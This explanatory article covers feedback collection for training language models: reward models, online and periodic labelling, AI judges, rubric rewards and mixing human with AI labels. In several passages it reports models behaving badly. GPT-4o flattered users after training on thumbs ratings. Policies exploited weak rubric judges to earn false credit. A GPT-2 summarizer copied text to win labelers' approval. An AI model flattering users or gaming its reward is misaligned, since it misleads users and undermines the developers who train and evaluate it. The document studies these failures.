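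Adding a useful signal can cause this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.8 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.24 lower overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher.

OpenAI released the update because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. It had no test specifically for sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting one that has learned to please them.

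In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not say in either account how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings alone, or whether it used them directly or trained a reward model on them. We therefore can't conclude from this case that a learned reward was at fault. Using the ratings directly could have produced the same flattery, because users' real preferences favored it.

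### Separating model errors from human errors

A developer can locate the fault by having two groups judge the highest-scoring responses. Ordinary raters judge them under the same conditions as the raters who supplied the labels, and experts check them with enough time and all the relevant material.

If the ordinary raters reject a response that the reward model scored highly, the reward model has predicted them wrongly, as happened with the over-optimized summaries. A larger reward model, more labels or retraining on fresh labels can help by improving coverage of unfamiliar responses. A live panel would have avoided most of the problem.

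If the ordinary raters approve the response and the experts reject it, the fault is in the human judgments. The wrong answers that raters approved in the reading task are an example, although missing text in the training setup probably made them more common. Much of the flattery in GPT-4o also came from human judgments, together with OpenAI's decision about how much weight to give users' ratings. More labels from the same people would not help. Raters need more time, better evidence or relevant expertise. Where an answer can be checked automatically, the trainer can reward correctness directly.

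Some failures come from both the labelers' judgments and the reward model's errors. In the test with edited summaries, both the labelers and the reward model chose the improved version less often when the edit made it shorter, but the drop was about twice as large for the reward model. A reward model that predicted these labelers perfectly would therefore still have shown about half the drop, though some of the labelers' drop may reflect the quality of the edits.

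## Collecting new human labels during training

When a developer collects all the labels before training, the reward model learns only from responses that earlier models wrote. As a compromise, the developer can have people label a small share of the policy's current responses, update the reward model with these labels, and continue training. The reward model still scores the other responses.

Suppose the starting policy flatters the user in one response per million. A set of 50,000 comparisons, or 100,000 responses, has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. If the reward model overrates flattery, training may raise the rate to 5% of responses. Then 200 comparisons of the new policy's responses would contain about 20 examples, and if raters dislike them, their labels could correct the reward model.

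### Three schedules

In *offline* collection, people label responses from the starting policy, and the developer then trains the reward model and the policy once. *Periodic* collection repeats this in rounds, and in each new round people label responses from the latest policy. In *online* collection, people label a small batch of responses, the developer updates the reward model and the policy slightly, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

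*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared all three schedules at Google DeepMind. The periodic version collected 25,600 comparisons per round, then retrained both models from their starting points on all the comparisons so far. Shorter rounds improve the result but require more retraining. The online version avoids this retraining because it continues from the current weights.

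The schedules also affect when raters have to work. If 20,000 comparisons arrive in batches of 64, training stops about 313 times. Ten people who take two minutes per comparison need 13 minutes for each batch, or 67 hours in total. On a periodic schedule, they do the same amount of work but can spread it over weeks, and the developer has time to check it.

### From online collection to rounds

Christiano and colleagues had already collected labels during training for Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers picked the best response from each set of four. The model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

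The summarization runs used up to 60,000 labels for two million training responses, or one label for every 33 responses. In the online runs, some labels came before training and the rest followed a schedule. After a fraction f of training, the share of these later labels that labelers had to have finished was

1 − (1 − f)².

They therefore had to finish 44% in the first quarter of training and 75% by the halfway point. If they fell behind, training paused. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

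Online collection made no clear difference to the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the online model's continuations 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for descriptiveness. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. The figure for news articles is 65%. Even the lower figures may partly reflect luck, because each came from a single pair of training runs. In another comparison on Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

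Ziegler and colleagues also ran a simulation that replaced the labelers with a program for scoring how positive a text was. Training a reward model on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices worked nearly as well as using the program's score as the reward for every response. This is good evidence that a modest number of labels can replace direct scoring when the judgments are consistent and the task is simple.

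Although online collection produced better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided against doing it fully online. A fault in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. In an early version that asked for ratings from 1 to 10, labelers also changed their standards as the policy changed. They recommended collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

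Later projects also used several stages of RLHF. Lambert cites the early versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as examples, and says that data collection for Llama 2 had 14 stages. Asghari and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant with showing that periodic updates improve performance. These projects changed many things between stages, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fresh labels.

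### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The DeepMind experiment gives a more controlled comparison. Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They set aside another 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

In their best method, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. These form 120 possible pairs per prompt, and the method sends only one of them for judgment. To choose it, the reward model uses an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared language model. Each network predicts the probability that one response would beat the other, and the method selects the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance.

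Each ensemble member has a trained part and a fixed random part. The random parts make the members' predictions differ until training on labels brings them closer, so the variance tends to stay high for unfamiliar kinds of response. Together, the extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

For one prompt, the policy had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a rater's choice between them would settle which answer people consider correct.

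After each batch of 64 choices, the trainer updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy learns from the judged pairs and from pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. It then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The reward model scores these responses, but they receive no new labels. In each cycle the policy writes 2,048 responses, of which people would judge only 128.

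The policy update resembles REINFORCE, with the predicted probability of winning minus one half as the reward. A response with a 60% chance of winning gets +0.1, and its rival gets −0.1. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward, which they call an "affirmative nudge". With a constant of 0.01, for example, the two rewards become +0.11 and −0.09. They also penalized the policy for moving away from a running average of its recent weights instead of from a fixed reference model.

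With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training with 200,000. At the earlier rate of 67 cents per comparison, the labels would cost $13,000 instead of $133,000. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so how the pairs are chosen explains only part of the saving.

The researchers also tried updating the policy from the choices without a reward model. These variants did somewhat better than offline training but were not competitive with the online method that used a reward model. Both kinds of system received fresh labels throughout training, so the comparison is relevant to the choice between direct and learned rewards. The method with a reward model probably did better because the model could apply each choice to many responses that nobody had judged. The experiment did not include a panel that rated every response, so it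 doesn't show how well a policy would do with unlimited direct feedback.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback chose between responses in place of human raters. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random according to that probability. This simulated random errors, but not fatigue or groups of raters with opposing tastes. The same model also judged the final policies, so the evaluation could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues' evaluation with a "gold" model had the same weakness.

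The paper's best-known claim is that one million choices would match a billion collected offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to at most 200,000 choices, and the offline curve is extended to 5,000 times as many choices as anyone tested. The tenfold gain was measured in simulation and is much better supported. It is also larger than the two- to fivefold gains the paper reports from earlier work, though the researchers deliberately left out some details needed to reproduce it.

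### Informative and confusing pairs

A label is informative if the answer would change the reward model's predictions. Suppose half the members of an ensemble give response A a 90% chance of beating B, and the other half give it a 10% chance. If a rater picks A, the evidence favours the first half by nine to one. Now suppose every member predicts 50%. The average prediction is still 50%, but all the members gave the rater's choice the same probability, so the label can't show which of them is right.

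A method that considers only the average prediction treats both pairs as uncertain. The variance between members distinguishes them, but choosing pairs by variance can still lead to a poor choice. If two responses are in a language that the raters can't read, the members may disagree because they were trained on few similar responses, and the raters' guesses won't show which response is better.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) nevertheless argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this some support, because the information one comparison gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 90%, so comparing a near-tie measures the gap more precisely. But a policy gains little from knowing the exact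 difference between two almost equal responses, and raters are least consistent on such pairs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing pairs of responses for fine-tuning a policy with DPO and for training a reward model. Thirty open models wrote responses to each prompt. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

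| Pair chosen for judgment | Gain in policy's average score | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Probable best and probable worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model's and small model's responses, without a judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Using a threshold of 0.02 for a meaningful difference, the researchers found that choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and about as good for reward models. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked better for both purposes. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. A large gap gives DPO a clear example of what to prefer, whereas two strong answers may differ only in ways that hardly matter.

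These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, but the two systems used the selected pairs differently. Asghari and colleagues used uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trained the policy partly on pairs with the highest and lowest scores. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy only on the pairs they had selected for labelling. A pair that is useful for improving the reward model may be poor training data for the policy. This doesn't explain why uncertain pairs also failed to produce a clearly better reward model in Melikidze and colleagues' work.

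The labels in this study came from an AI judge, and the last row suggests they were not always needed. For DPO, assuming that a large Qwen model always beats a small one worked as well as any method with a judge. The resulting reward model was poor, probably because it was trained on only two models' responses.

Choosing pairs with large gaps does not reliably help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently beat random pairs in online DPO, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. All the responses to a prompt came from the same policy, so even the largest differences were probably smaller than those among responses from 30 models.

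Active selection did help when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. With one of the judges, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges, so active selection might still help with larger models or human labels. A developer who pays experts could accept the extra computing if it saved enough labels, but this study found no such saving.

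### Theory and rival methods

Exploration can also fail by comparing the wrong responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Response A is the best, and B and C are equally bad. The learner has not yet compared B or C with A, so it treats both as promising and samples them often. It then compares B with C, which reveals nothing about how they compare with A.

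They proved that one published method can remain stuck in this way for a very long time. With a maximum reward of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, it has at least a 16% chance of still performing badly after 11,000 comparisons. Always comparing new responses with those of a fixed starting model does not solve the problem, because a bad starting model loses nearly every time and the result is predictable. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their guarantees apply to a simplified problem with a short list of responses and no prompts, so their value for language models has not yet been shown.

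In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) record the kinds of comparison already collected and add a bonus for kinds that the record covers poorly. After three rounds, their model scored 41.6 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 40.1 for the best competing method and 36.1 for online DPO without a bonus. However, doubling the weight of the bonus to encourage more exploration cut the win rate on a related test from 92.8% to 89.6%.

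They also found that comparing two responses from the current policy worked slightly better than comparing one from the previous policy with one from the starting model (win rates of 92.5% and 91.7%). This fits Li and Yan's warning about fixed starting models but doesn't test their scheme. A reward model supplied the preferences in these experiments too.

A developer can choose the rater as well as the pair of responses to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that select both together. For example, a question about drug doses would go to a pharmacist, and a question about tone would go to a less expensive rater.

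In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), the reward model scores most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger AI judge. The training algorithm uses the judge's answers immediately in the policy update. A small human panel could replace the AI judge, so that rewards would come directly from humans for the uncertain pairs and from the reward model for the rest. Training would then have to wait for the panel, but the panel would judge far fewer pairs than if it rated them all.

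### Feedback from product users

Lambert describes several ways a company with a popular product can collect new labels without hiring raters. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the image generator Midjourney offers several images and records which one the user selects. A single thumbs-up doesn't compare two responses, but some training algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from it directly. Companies may instead use such feedback only to evaluate models.

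These labels have two advantages over bought ones. They come from real requests, and the responses being labeled come from a recent version of the policy. Cursor's training of Tab relies on both.

The main drawback is that users choose whether to respond. Suppose an honest style satisfies 80% of users and a flattering style satisfies 70%. Each style reaches 100,000 people, and 1% of them normally click thumbs up or thumbs down. The honest style gets 800 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, an approval rate of 80%. If flattery makes satisfied users three times as likely to click, the flattering style gets 2,100 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, an approval rate of 88%, even though it satisfies fewer people.

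The company could reduce this error by asking a random sample of users for their opinion and following up with those who don't answer, but users would still prefer answers that agree with them. Lambert mentions that the researcher John Schulman has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. A company that hires raters can assign the two tasks to different people, but in product feedback the user who writes the prompt also rates the response.

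The documented cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the kind of feedback matters more than the amount. A programmer who accepts a bad edit from Tab has to fix it, whereas the thumbs ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery had no consequences for users who rated wrongly. The eBay customers' searches and star ratings differed in the same way. Even careful users can miss a fault that appears months later, so a company still needs people to check for such faults.

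### The work left for small expert panels

A few experts can't rate millions of responses, but they can set the standard for the people and models that do. They start by writing the guidelines. For the GPT-2 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues gave their data supplier written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

Their summarization guidelines told labelers to penalize false statements but didn't mention copying. The policy trained only with reinforcement learning learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying was an easy way to avoid errors, and labelers may have checked for it because that let them work quickly. An expert who read a few dozen summaries early in training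 could have noticed the pattern and changed the instructions.

Experts can also check the labels. The supplier had a small group of trusted labelers answer many questions, kept the questions on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work to identify careless freelancers. The researchers later labelled some of the same Reddit comparisons themselves. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. This suggests that the researchers and labelers applied different standards, in addition to making random errors.

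Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a response when they disagree about which of several flawed responses is best. Two experts may name different faults and still agree that both are real. Unlike a vote for one response, their descriptions can then improve the guidelines.

Experts should also keep auditing the reward model's highest-scoring responses as the policy changes, because each new version of the policy can expose new errors in the reward model. The response pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees are also worth reading.

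Someone must also be able to stop the training. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism that would let any labeler stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

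The last task is to judge the finished policy independently of the labelers whose choices trained it. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy. The copying model produced 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. This small test showed that the policy was truthful mainly because it copied, which the large preference test could not show.

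This work is affordable even at expert rates. If three experts each label 100 examples for the guidelines, check 500 labels and make 500 comparisons of the final policy, at two minutes per item, they need 110 hours in total. At $111 an hour, that costs about $12,000.

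## Using language models as the raters

A developer can also replace the human raters with an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or rate responses. The judge can compare pairs of responses before training, and the developer then fits a reward model to its choices. The judge can also score every response during training, as a live panel would, but much faster because many copies can run at once.

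### From a judge's output to a reward

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested both methods at Google with PaLM 2 language models. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For each comparison, they gave the judge model a Reddit post and two summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its answer.

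The order of the summaries can affect the result, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. If summary A gets 70% in one order and 50% in the other, its label is 60%. The reward model trains on this label just as it would on one from a panel that split three to two.

For direct scoring, the judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. If the judge puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8, the average is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled this average to a range from −1 to 1.

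### The RLAIF experiments

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. They trained one reward model on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by the largest PaLM 2 model, then used each reward model to train a small policy. Three people assessed each set of responses.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
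|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

People preferred responses from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the policy trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, so neither source of labels was clearly better. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Correcting for length lowered their win rates against that model to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

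The large judge agreed with people on 78% of summary comparisons, while earlier estimates of agreement between people were 73% to 77%. But the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, so it probably overstates the judge's agreement with people on all pairs. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of these high-confidence pairs.

The direct-scoring experiment is especially relevant to the choice between a panel and a reward model because it compares direct scoring with a reward model over a full run, which is too expensive to do with human raters. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge for both methods. When it scored every summary directly, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. When a reward model was trained on the judge's comparisons instead, they preferred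 the policy's summaries 68% of the time. When people compared the two policies with each other, they preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

The researchers suggest two reasons: the reward model copies the judge imperfectly, and it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. The experiment supports using a rater directly when its judgments are cheap enough. It doesn't show that direct scoring beats a reward model trained on a much better judge's labels, because the researchers did not compare policies trained in these two ways.

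### What AI judgments cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices in September 2023, which includes judging each pair a second time with the responses in reverse order. A human comparison cost $0.67 through Google's labelling service, the same as in the earlier examples, which assumed two minutes of work at $20 an hour. Scoring a single response uses the judge once instead of twice, so it would cost about $0.03. The table applies these prices to the run with two million responses.

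| Rater | Every response scored directly | 50,000 comparisons for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| People | $3.4 million, with five ratings each | $33,000 |
| AI judge, 2023 prices | $60,000, with one score each | $3,000 |

An AI judge makes direct scoring affordable, but direct scoring still costs about 20 times as much as having the judge label pairs for a reward model. The reward model must also be run on every response it scores, but it can be much smaller than the judge.

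The choice of judge still affects the budget. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say that the open model GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, and that this is partly why developers often use weaker judges. Their experiments show the problems that weaker judges can cause.

### Rubric rewards

A judge that gives a single score from 1 to 10 has to use its own criteria for a good response. With a rubric, an expert writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

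Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well. An expert writes three criteria, and the judge checks two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Names a warning sign, such as unusual bruising | 0.3 | Met | Met |
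| **Reward** | | 1.3/2.0 = **0.65** | 1.0/2.0 = **0.50** |

The update favours answer 1 because it contains the most important fact. An answer that met all three criteria would earn 1.

An expert writes the rubric for each prompt once, and the judge can apply it to any number of responses. Suppose a rubric takes half an hour to write and the expert earns $111 an hour. Rubrics for 3,500 prompts then cost about $194,000. If the policy instead writes 16 responses to each prompt and a panel of five experts rates them, with each expert spending a minute on each response, one pass through the prompts costs about $518,000. A second pass with the panel costs another $518,000, while reusing the rubrics takes no more expert time.

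*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a set of this size. The researchers trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and kept another 1,000 for testing. HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 medical conversations for which doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. Some runs used reference answers, which are examples of a good response.

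| Reward used in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors' rubrics when the AI had a reference answer, and clearly worse when it didn't. Experts may therefore contribute as much by writing or approving one good answer per prompt as by writing the criteria.

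The best results came from a variant of the weighted sum in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, so exact weights were unnecessary. However, the weighted sum is easier to inspect because a developer can see which criteria produced the reward.

HealthBench grades answers against written criteria, as rubric training does, so it favours that method. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the finished policies, so its errors could have raised both scores. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check. Rubric training improved on plain scoring by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

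### How a policy exploits a rubric

A judge can credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In the warfarin example, answer 2 mentions bruising but not the risk of bleeding. If the judge counts this as a warning about bleeding, the answer's reward rises from 0.50 to 1, and training favours the answer that leaves out the most important fact.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The table shows how many of these credits all three rejected.

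| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Eventually, most of the new credits the weaker judge gave the policy were false. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

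The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

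A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. An answer that met all three warfarin criteria would earn 1 even if it also recommended a dangerous dose. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

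About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than anticipating everything that could be wrong with it. An automated process produced these rubrics, but even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, about 76% of the weight was for including something.

Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the AI-written criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the final score. They suggest that writing useful criteria of this kind often takes human expertise. Experts who audit the highest-scoring answers could add criteria for the faults they find. But all of Mahmoud and colleagues' checks relied on language models, and they ran each training setup only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

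### Panels of AI judges

At $0.03 per score, a panel of five AI judges would cost about $300,000 for the two-million-response run, less than a tenth of what five human raters would cost. But a panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data often make the same ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common choice as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

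The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the earlier formula for correlated errors, and five judges provide 90% of that benefit. Adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data for online shops. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family adds more to a panel than a new prompt for the same model. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

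| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Studies differ on whether a panel is better than its best member. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best judge 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, because weaker judges outvoted it. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. A panel may still be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires human labels.

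Choosing judges that make different errors improves a panel's accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with models that were less accurate on their own but made different errors. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

They also tested how well 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, an ideal panel would divide its votes the same way. On three tasks, the 32 judges matched the human split about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A developer who wants the reward to reflect disagreement among users would therefore learn more from a handful of people than from dozens of models.

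Asking one language model repeatedly is not equivalent to asking a panel of raters. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per comparison and averaged the results, but agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Unlike a person, who may correct a careless error on a second reading, a model can make the same error every time.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human ones, the policy did no better than with human labels alone. Mixed schemes instead use the AI judge for most pairs and save human labels for those it is likely to get wrong.

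*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders and, if the judge's choice changes, either declaring a tie or asking a person. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the largest model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs. At that rate, people would have to judge about 9,000 of 50,000 comparisons, which would cost $6,000 instead of the $33,000 for judging them all. The smallest model did so in 56% of pairs, so a cheaper judge could cost more overall because people would have to judge more comparisons. Running both orders doesn't catch errors that are unrelated to order, such as a consistent preference for long answers.

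*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find doubtful labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the method trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it then subtracts the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from the score for the one GPT-4o chose. Suppose GPT-4o chose response A, but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. The difference is −0.7, so this label conflicts with the pattern the reward model learned from the other labels and may be wrong.

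The method sorts the pairs by this difference. It assumes that labels with a large positive difference are right and reverses those with the most negative differences without human review. People label the pairs with the next most negative differences, where the reward model's evidence is weaker. The trainer then fits a new reward model to the human labels, each counted four times, and to the AI labels that seem reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

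The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. It needed human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs (roughly 10,000) and 7% of the summary pairs (roughly 6,500). The researchers trained policies on the resulting labels with DPO and used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare those policies with the supervised model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
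|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Choosing the doubtful pairs worked much better than choosing pairs at random. But the "human" labels in the first four rows were adapted from existing ones, not collected for the experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions, and used the corrected labels whenever the method called for a person's opinion.

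The share of 6% to 7% is probably too optimistic. Real raters would make more errors, and their choices would be harder for a reward model to predict. The corrections also required the full set of human labels, which a developer using this method would not have.

The method can also miss systematic errors by the AI judge. If the judge consistently overrates long answers, the reward model learns the same preference and treats those labels as reliable, so people don't usually review them. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the apparently reliable labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a serious mismatch but could miss a modest one.

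### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives mathematics and programming as examples. In mathematics, the program can compare the final number with the known solution, and in programming, it can run the model's code on tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a rubric with a single criterion.

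Such checks are fast, cheap and consistent, but they cover only what someone has specified. A program can pass easy tests and still be wrong, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two easiest tests. Someone also has to supply the problems, the correct answers and the tests.

A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one project therefore added rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematical solutions. Another project used automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and this combination worked better than either reward alone.

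Human judgment is still needed for questions that no reference answer can settle. A program can test whether code sorts a list correctly, but people have to judge whether an explanation suits a beginner, whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or how much detail a worried patient wants. An AI judge can estimate those judgments, but only people can confirm the estimates.

### The case for and against human labels

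There is good evidence that developers can do without most human labels for familiar tasks. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews studies of subjective tasks and concludes that well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. In one of these studies, GPT-4 matched the consensus of human raters more often than an individual rater did. This is plausible because a single human rating contains a lot of random error.

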